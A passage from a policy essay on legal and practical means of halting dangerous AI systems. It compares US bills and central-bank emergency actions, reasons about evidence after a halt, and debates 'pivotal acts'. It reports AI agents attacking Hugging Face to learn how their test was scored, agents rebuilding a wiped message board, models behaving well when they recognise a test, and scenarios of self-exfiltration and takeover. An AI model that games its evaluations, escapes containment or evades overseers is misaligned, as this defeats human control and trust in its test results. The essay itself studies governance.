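| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable on a new finding; a fast hearing at which the government must prove its case | Introduced; a sponsor has outlined changes |
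| Rasser's proposal | New independent agency | A credible and acute threat, checked within 72 hours | Temporary order, written determination within 30 days, then the courts | No bill |

### How the proposals would have handled June and July

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or cause $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, Lutnick could hardly have found that Fable 5 posed such a risk. If Sacks described it accurately, Lutnick perhaps could have, but he would have had to put the finding in writing and defend it at a hearing. Either way, the public would have been more likely to learn whether the government had a case.

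As introduced, the bill makes the new procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a leading model because of catastrophic risk. Lutnick called the danger an export problem, and a commerce secretary could try to avoid the procedure by doing the same. If the secretary hesitates in a real emergency, nobody else in the federal government may stop the model because of catastrophic risk, and the bill does not oblige the secretary to act on a warning.

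Rasser would match the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would require a fix and monitoring, a moderate risk would require restricted access, and only an acute threat would require an emergency order. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a better filter, roughly what the mildest remedy would have produced without the shutdown. Under Rasser's proposal, the restrictions would have lapsed if the evidence had not held up within the deadlines.

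He argues that the agency could review an advanced model in 72 hours, even though developers spend months testing their own, because it would check one specific claim against results it already had from testing the model before release. This works well for a case like Amazon's jailbreak, but less well for a model the developer has not yet submitted for testing, such as the one OpenAI was using in July. The agency would also need far more people than CAISI, which by his count has about 30 staff and has received around $30 million since 2024.

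The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured tests. OpenAI's breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and an operator that offers such a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exclude a model in its first week on the market, as Fable 5 was in June, unless regulators counted earnings from earlier versions.

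The FRONTIER Act is better on this point, because it covers models that a company uses only internally and treats a loss of control over one as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report it, rather than the 15 days allowed under the Kill Switch Act. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so even a 72-hour deadline could have fallen as the attack was ending. Only the outside bodies that monitor the largest developers, perhaps five companies, would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary.

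Both bills therefore depend on the developer to notice and report the emergency. Government officials may also struggle to tell whether an AI system is behind a disruption. After outages hit Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, the Trump administration insisted that they were not linked (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

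### What Congress might pass

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the House to pass his Kill Switch Act before the present Congress ends in early January. The bill is still in committee. Lieu's party elected him to its fourth-ranking House post in November. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to rush a similar requirement for companies to build a kill switch through the Senate. *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026) reports that another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked the attempt.

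As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later she had not published the text. OpenAI has called for compulsory national rules, and Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Companies that support such a law may also hope to shape it, and a single national standard would be cheaper to follow than fifty state ones.

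Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their congressional vote. The law firm sees bipartisan support for rules on advanced models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost.

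Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, it would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

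## How far the central-bank cases carry over to AI

An American official who wants to stop a dangerous AI system quickly has to stretch laws written for something else, much as the Fed did when it took a majority stake in AIG. Like a bank run, an AI emergency may leave officials only a few days to act, and few outsiders can check the experts' judgement in that time. The comparison is weaker on other points.

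| Point | Central banks, 2008 to 2012 | AI emergency, late 2026 | Does it favour the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior legal mandate | Statutes and a treaty with disputed limits | In the United States, no law written for halting an AI system | No |
| Agreed aim | Stable prices, and a vaguer wish for financial stability | Avoiding catastrophe, with no agreement on how much risk to accept | Partly |
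| Who is on the other side | Mostly borrowers who wanted help | A developer that may refuse to stop | No |
| Reversibility | Borrowers can repay a loan, but a failed firm rarely comes back | A company can restart a paused model, but perhaps nobody can recall one that has spread | Yes, for a short halt |
| People abroad | Taxpayers shared risks they had not voted for | Users and possible victims live in every country | Yes, as a warning |
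| Visible results | Bond yields and withdrawals changed within hours or days | Often there is nothing to see | No |
| Answerability afterwards | Courts, legislators and auditors could review the decision | The same for an ordinary halt, but perhaps nobody for a permanent one | Depends on the act |

### Stopping a developer that wants to continue

An official who halted an AI system would have less legal authority to cite than Draghi, who could point to an article in the ECB's statute that allows the bank to buy bonds in the market. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws and other instruments on AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None fully sets out how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

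Most of the central banks' disputed actions gave help that the recipients wanted. AIG's directors accepted harsh terms because the alternative was bankruptcy, and no country had to apply for the OMT. An AI agency would confront a developer that may think the danger is imaginary and stands to lose a lot of money. The ECB's threats to cut off Irish and Cypriot banks resemble this more closely than its bond purchases do, and many people who defend the bond purchases condemn the letter to Ireland. The closest financial example is probably Silicon Valley Bank, which regulators seized from its owners in a morning. But a statute clearly authorized them to do so, so the example supports passing a law more than it supports acting without one.

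A promise alone can end a financial panic, as the OMT did. A government that announced it was ready to halt AI systems might make developers more careful, but the announcement would not stop a system already out of control. Somebody would have to find it and switch it off. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), this is fairly straightforward while the system stays in data centres. If it has spread widely across personal computers, a shutdown may not be technically possible.

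Switching off a known copy also leaves open whether others are still running, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in the summer. It rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

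Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 percent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible and the system could act on its own, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means rather than of legal authority. The central banks never had that problem, since they could always create more money.

A short halt is easier to undo than many of the central banks' choices. Fable 5 came back after eighteen days, but Lehman's collapse could not be reversed. An official can therefore justify pausing a model for three days on weaker evidence than deleting it would require. Even a pause can do harm, though. Perez notes that stopping an escalator without good reason can injure the people on it. Similarly, a hospital that relied on a halted model might suffer losses that restarting the model would not repair.

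AI policy has no equivalent of a 2 percent inflation target to settle how much risk is acceptable, or how much useful AI is worth giving up to reduce it. This lack of an agreed aim is a strong reason against giving an agency the kind of freedom that central banks have over interest rates. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with emergency lending, because in 2008 Congress had not given the Fed a general aim of financial stability either.

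The ECB's experience is a warning about decisions that cross borders. Slovak taxpayers shared the risk of its promise to Spain, but their central bank at least had a seat on the Governing Council. The people in Paris who lost Fable 5 in June had no representative in the Commerce Department, and would have had none if it had ignored a real danger. An American agency also can't halt a system in China. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have checked each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to admit each other's inspectors to missile sites. That agreement took years to negotiate, so the precedent is more useful for preventing an emergency than for handling one.

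### Two papers that borrow from banking

Two papers from 2026 draw detailed comparisons with central banks and bank regulation, though neither is mainly about emergency rescues. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) treats central banks as the best-developed example of giving power to people who know more than their overseers. Central bankers publish their reasoning, answer legislators' questions and can lose their posts when their terms end. These checks work because legislators, helped by staff economists, can judge for themselves whether inflation is on target. The checks are also fairly independent of each other, so a central bank that explains itself badly may still face a well-informed committee.

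Rost then imagines giving a limited public role to an AI system far more capable than any human. Its overseers could not follow its reasons, assess its answers or tell when it deserved a sanction, so the checks would fail together. Suppose each of three checks misses 30 percent of bad decisions. If they fail independently, about 3 percent of bad decisions get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all miss the same decisions because the overseers lack the understanding that every check depends on, 30 percent get through.

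This account of central banks fits interest rates better than emergency lending. The European Parliament cannot remove the ECB's president, and Congress barred its auditors from judging whether the Fed's emergency programmes made economic sense. Rost is also writing about an AI system that holds authority, while in most AI emergencies people would be trying to stop an AI system. The argument still matters for an agency that has to ask the developer what its evidence means or relies on AI to analyse it. In June, secrecy was a bigger obstacle than the gap in expertise, which was not yet that wide.

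*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts Basel III, the international bank rules that regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis. Basel III makes banks with riskier assets fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money. Mehta would similarly make AI companies accept tighter controls, such as isolated networks, slower deployment and independent audits, on riskier internal systems.

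One of Mehta's measures multiplies the computing power used to train a model by scores from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and its reach. A model with computing power of 100, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 scores 40, and doubling its reach raises the score to 80. Another measure counts hours of expert testing but discounts tests with limited access, so 1,000 hours of testing by fully independent experts count as only 200 if they use the public interface alone. Companies would also write shutdown plans, like the "living wills" that explain how authorities could close a large bank safely.

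Mehta acknowledges where the analogy fails. No market continuously reprices an AI company's risk, and AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters rather than years. If bank rules fail, a central bank can still flood the system with money, but Mehta sees no equivalent remedy once an AI system with the wrong goals has spread. In Bernanke's terms, AI rules would be a fire code for an industry that may have no fire department. This difference supports borrowing more from the rules that came after 2008 than from the rescues.

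Mehta also worries that the government could use safety reports for surveillance or to punish companies that fall out of favour. That worry is reasonable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The paper's safeguards include court review and an end date that only the legislature can extend. One of Mehta's options is to send the reports to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, whose letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

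### Why quiet afterwards proves little

Bond yields can fall within hours of a speech, and such a fall is strong evidence that the speech worked. Suppose an observer thinks a promise to buy bonds has a 50 percent chance of calming investors. Yields have an 80 percent chance of falling by a percentage point if the promise works, and a 2 percent chance of falling that much because of other news if it doesn't. After seeing the fall, the observer should be about 98 percent confident that the promise worked (0.40 / 0.41).

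A successful halt of an AI system often produces no such signal. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a threat is real, and that halting the system stops 90 percent of real threats. Suppose also that any real threat that nobody stops causes a visible catastrophe. There are three possibilities:

- The threat was not real, and nothing happens (80 percent).
- The threat was real, and the halt stopped it (18 percent).
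- The threat was real, and the halt failed (2 percent).

If no catastrophe follows, people can rule out only the case in which the threat was real and the halt failed. The chance that the threat was real then falls from 20 percent to 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18 percent, so the absence of a catastrophe does not vindicate the officials.

The more effective a halt is, the less people learn about whether the threat was real when no disaster follows. Suppose they initially put the chance that it was real at 20 percent. If the halt stops half of real threats, a period without disaster should lower that estimate to 11 percent, but if it stops all of them, the estimate should stay at 20. People who disagreed before the halt will also go on disagreeing. With a halt that stops 90 percent of real threats, a sceptic who started at 2 percent would end at 1.8, and a worried expert who started at 80 would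 end at 78.

The officials may still have been right to act. If the halt does 1 unit of harm and the catastrophe would do 100, the halt prevents an expected 18 units of harm (0.2 × 0.9 × 100). But four times out of five, the agency will have stopped a harmless system. An agency that makes good decisions will therefore seem to raise many false alarms, and outsiders may struggle to tell it from a reckless one.

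Waiting for proof is a poor alternative, because proof may come too late to prevent the harm. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that people can fully observe a loss of control only after they can no longer reliably contain the system or shut it down.

Evidence from the system itself could help much more than quiet does. If officials make the company preserve the halted model, investigators can later run it on isolated computers and see whether it does what officials feared. Suppose this test detects a real threat 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. A positive result would then raise the probability of a real threat from 18 percent to about 78 percent, and a negative result would lower it to about 5 percent. The test is less reliable if the model can recognise it and deliberately behave well, which Mehta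 says some advanced models have done. If this halves the chance of detecting a real threat, a negative result lowers the probability only to about 12 percent.

Logs, stored records of what a system did, helped after the summer's incidents. Investigators established that OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three break-ins, then a fourth. But logs are useful only if someone understands them. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May and did not realise what it meant until an audit in July.

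One argument against preserving a dangerous model is that someone might steal or restart it. The officials who fear the model most may therefore want to destroy it, even though it is the best evidence that they were right.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers judge the decision rather than the outcome, by asking whether officials disclosed their evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. This suits AI emergencies because the outcome is such weak evidence of whether the decision was sound, but it works only if officials write down their reasons before they act.

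### An agency with 72 hours

Suppose an AI safety agency learns on a Friday evening that an advanced system may copy itself out of a company's data centre within 72 hours. The evidence is credible but incomplete, and the agency's experts think there is a 20 percent chance that the threat is real. The company disagrees and keeps the system running. The agency is allowed to test systems and issue warnings, but no law clearly lets it halt one. Its lawyers think an old computer-security statute might just cover an order to disconnect the system.

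People who think results can justify action of doubtful authority would tell the agency to send the order if it passes Kreuder-Sonnen's proportionality test. The agency would have to choose the least harmful measure that would work, so it would order the data centre to disconnect and preserve the system rather than delete it. Schmidt's version of this view excuses missing authority only while the emergency lasts, so the agency would need proper authority to keep the system offline once the immediate danger had passed.

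This view is weakest on evidence. Kreuder-Sonnen asks whether a measure worked, and the agency may never be able to show that it did. If expected results count instead, the agency itself estimates both the probability and the size of the disaster, so an official who imagines a large enough disaster can justify halting almost anything. Suppose the halt causes a loss of 20 units. A 20 percent chance of losing 1,000 easily justifies it (0.2 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 180), but so does a 0.01 percent chance of losing 1 million (0.0001 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 90).

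Tucker would tell the agency to use all its existing powers and to take the decision to the president that night. Seventy-two hours is long enough for a president to hear from both the agency and the company, so following Tucker's rule would usually do little harm. If the president refuses, the agency does not send the order.

Tucker's rule is hardest to follow if the president refuses for a bad reason, such as friendship with the company's owner, or agrees but has no legal power to halt a private system. The agency's staff might then have to let the deadline pass without acting. Still, a refusal from someone who has seen the evidence should make them less confident in their own judgement. At 20 percent, reasonable people can disagree about whether to act, and if the staff acted and no disaster followed, that would not prove them right. Gross would let the agency's director break the law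 openly and accept the public's judgement, but the public would also have little evidence to judge by unless someone had preserved the system.

Menon's concern about legal doubt applies here too, since the agency could spend two of its three days consulting lawyers. He suggests that private firms prepare their own arrangements for financial crises in case regulators fail to act. Cloud companies could similarly write contracts that let them suspend a customer's system when the agency issues a formal warning. The agency can already issue such warnings, so it would not need new powers.

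A clear power to act is no use if nobody uses it. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and became trapped. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them could have, and he died ten days later. An official who expects blame for a false alarm has an extra reason to hesitate.

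White's view is mainly useful for deciding how the agency should act. The director could say publicly that the agency is going beyond its clear powers, admit that others might reasonably oppose the halt, and set a date for it to end. The legislature would then decide whether anyone may do this again. These steps would make it harder for a later government to treat the halt as a precedent.

The main weakness of this view is that it doesn't help the director decide whether to send the order on Sunday night. But White's warning about leaders who claim to have no choice is more persuasive for AI than for the euro. Opponents of a halt can rarely prove that the threat was imaginary, so a government with bad motives could repeatedly claim that it had no choice.

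If the president has the legal power and approves, supporters of all three views could probably accept a short, public halt that preserves the evidence. They would disagree most if the president refused.

### A company with the same evidence

A company that discovers the same danger in its own system can switch it off without asking anyone, and all three views would support that, but the company may not want to. Suppose it would lose 20 units by pausing, while a catastrophe would cause worldwide losses of 1,000, including 50 for the company. If pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of 180 for the world but only 9 for the company. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore keep the system running. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to name the person who can stop a system and to show that someone has used or tested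 that power.

If the system belongs to a competitor, the company has no public mandate and would profit from shutting it down. It may defend its own computers, as Hugging Face did in July when it stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Breaking into the competitor's servers would fail Kreuder-Sonnen's test if the company could instead take its evidence to the government or the competitor's cloud provider.

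Tucker's objection is stronger here than it is for central bankers, because legislators at least gave them their role. White could add that the competitor's customers and the wider public would have had no say in the decision. Both positions are hardest to defend if the government ignores the evidence and only hours remain, because a break-in might then be the only effective option. But the company would be attacking a rival based on evidence that nobody else had accepted.

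### A pivotal act

Writers on AI safety use the term "pivotal act" for a single action that would permanently end the danger from AI, or at least make a good outcome much more likely. In one common example, the first company to build a very powerful and safe AI uses it to disable every competing project, perhaps by destroying their chips.

*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) sets out the usual argument for why the first company to build very powerful AI safely should use it to stop other projects by force. The argument is that such AI could cause human extinction, and if the company lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build it unsafely.

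Critch accepts the danger but rejects the conclusion. Before the company had such a system, it could show its growing capabilities to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation. Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, but thinks AI companies should not be the ones planning to use them, because even the intention would frighten competitors and push them to take more risks. Critch's later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests pursuing the same result through many acts by many people and institutions.

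One participant in the discussion of that post argues that humanity is so far from taking the problem seriously that its present course has a negligible chance of ending well. On this view, people should look for whatever is most likely to succeed, whether a single act or a long process. Another participant, commenting on Critch's post, points out that political solutions can be frightening too, because somebody would control the forces that enforced a worldwide ban, and that a vague proposal may only sound safer. A contributor to *Pivotal acts means something specific* adds that general doubts about heroism don't help people recognise a real exception.

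If results can justify an act, ending the danger for good would justify a great deal, but those results would also be the hardest to check. After a perfectly effective act, no disaster would follow whether or not the danger had been real, so a 20 percent estimate of the danger would stay at 20 percent however much time passed. If the act also destroyed the other systems and their records, nobody could test whether those systems had been dangerous.

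Tucker's rule forbids a company from carrying out a pivotal act, and even a president could not approve one on behalf of the whole world. The rule would do the most harm if such an act really were the only way to prevent extinction, because obeying the rule would protect democratic control but let everyone who might exercise it die.

White's argument is strongest here, because the damage might be impossible to repair. The company that had disabled every other project would have unmatched power, and courts and legislatures might need its cooperation to act. The argument is weakest if the alternative is extinction, since democracy would not survive that either.

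Rost discusses Cincinnatus, whom Rome made dictator in 458 BC. He dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once, well within the six-month limit. Rost thinks such limits worked partly because a dictator who ignored them faced real consequences. A company that alone controlled the most powerful AI might face no such consequences.

Much of the disagreement about pivotal acts is about how likely ordinary institutions are to deal with the danger in time. Ruling out the act could be catastrophic if they have almost no chance, but if they have a reasonable chance, the act would create an unchecked power to remove a danger that others might have handled. The central-bank cases are little help in estimating that chance, because the people who made those decisions never became powerful enough to escape review by courts and legislatures.
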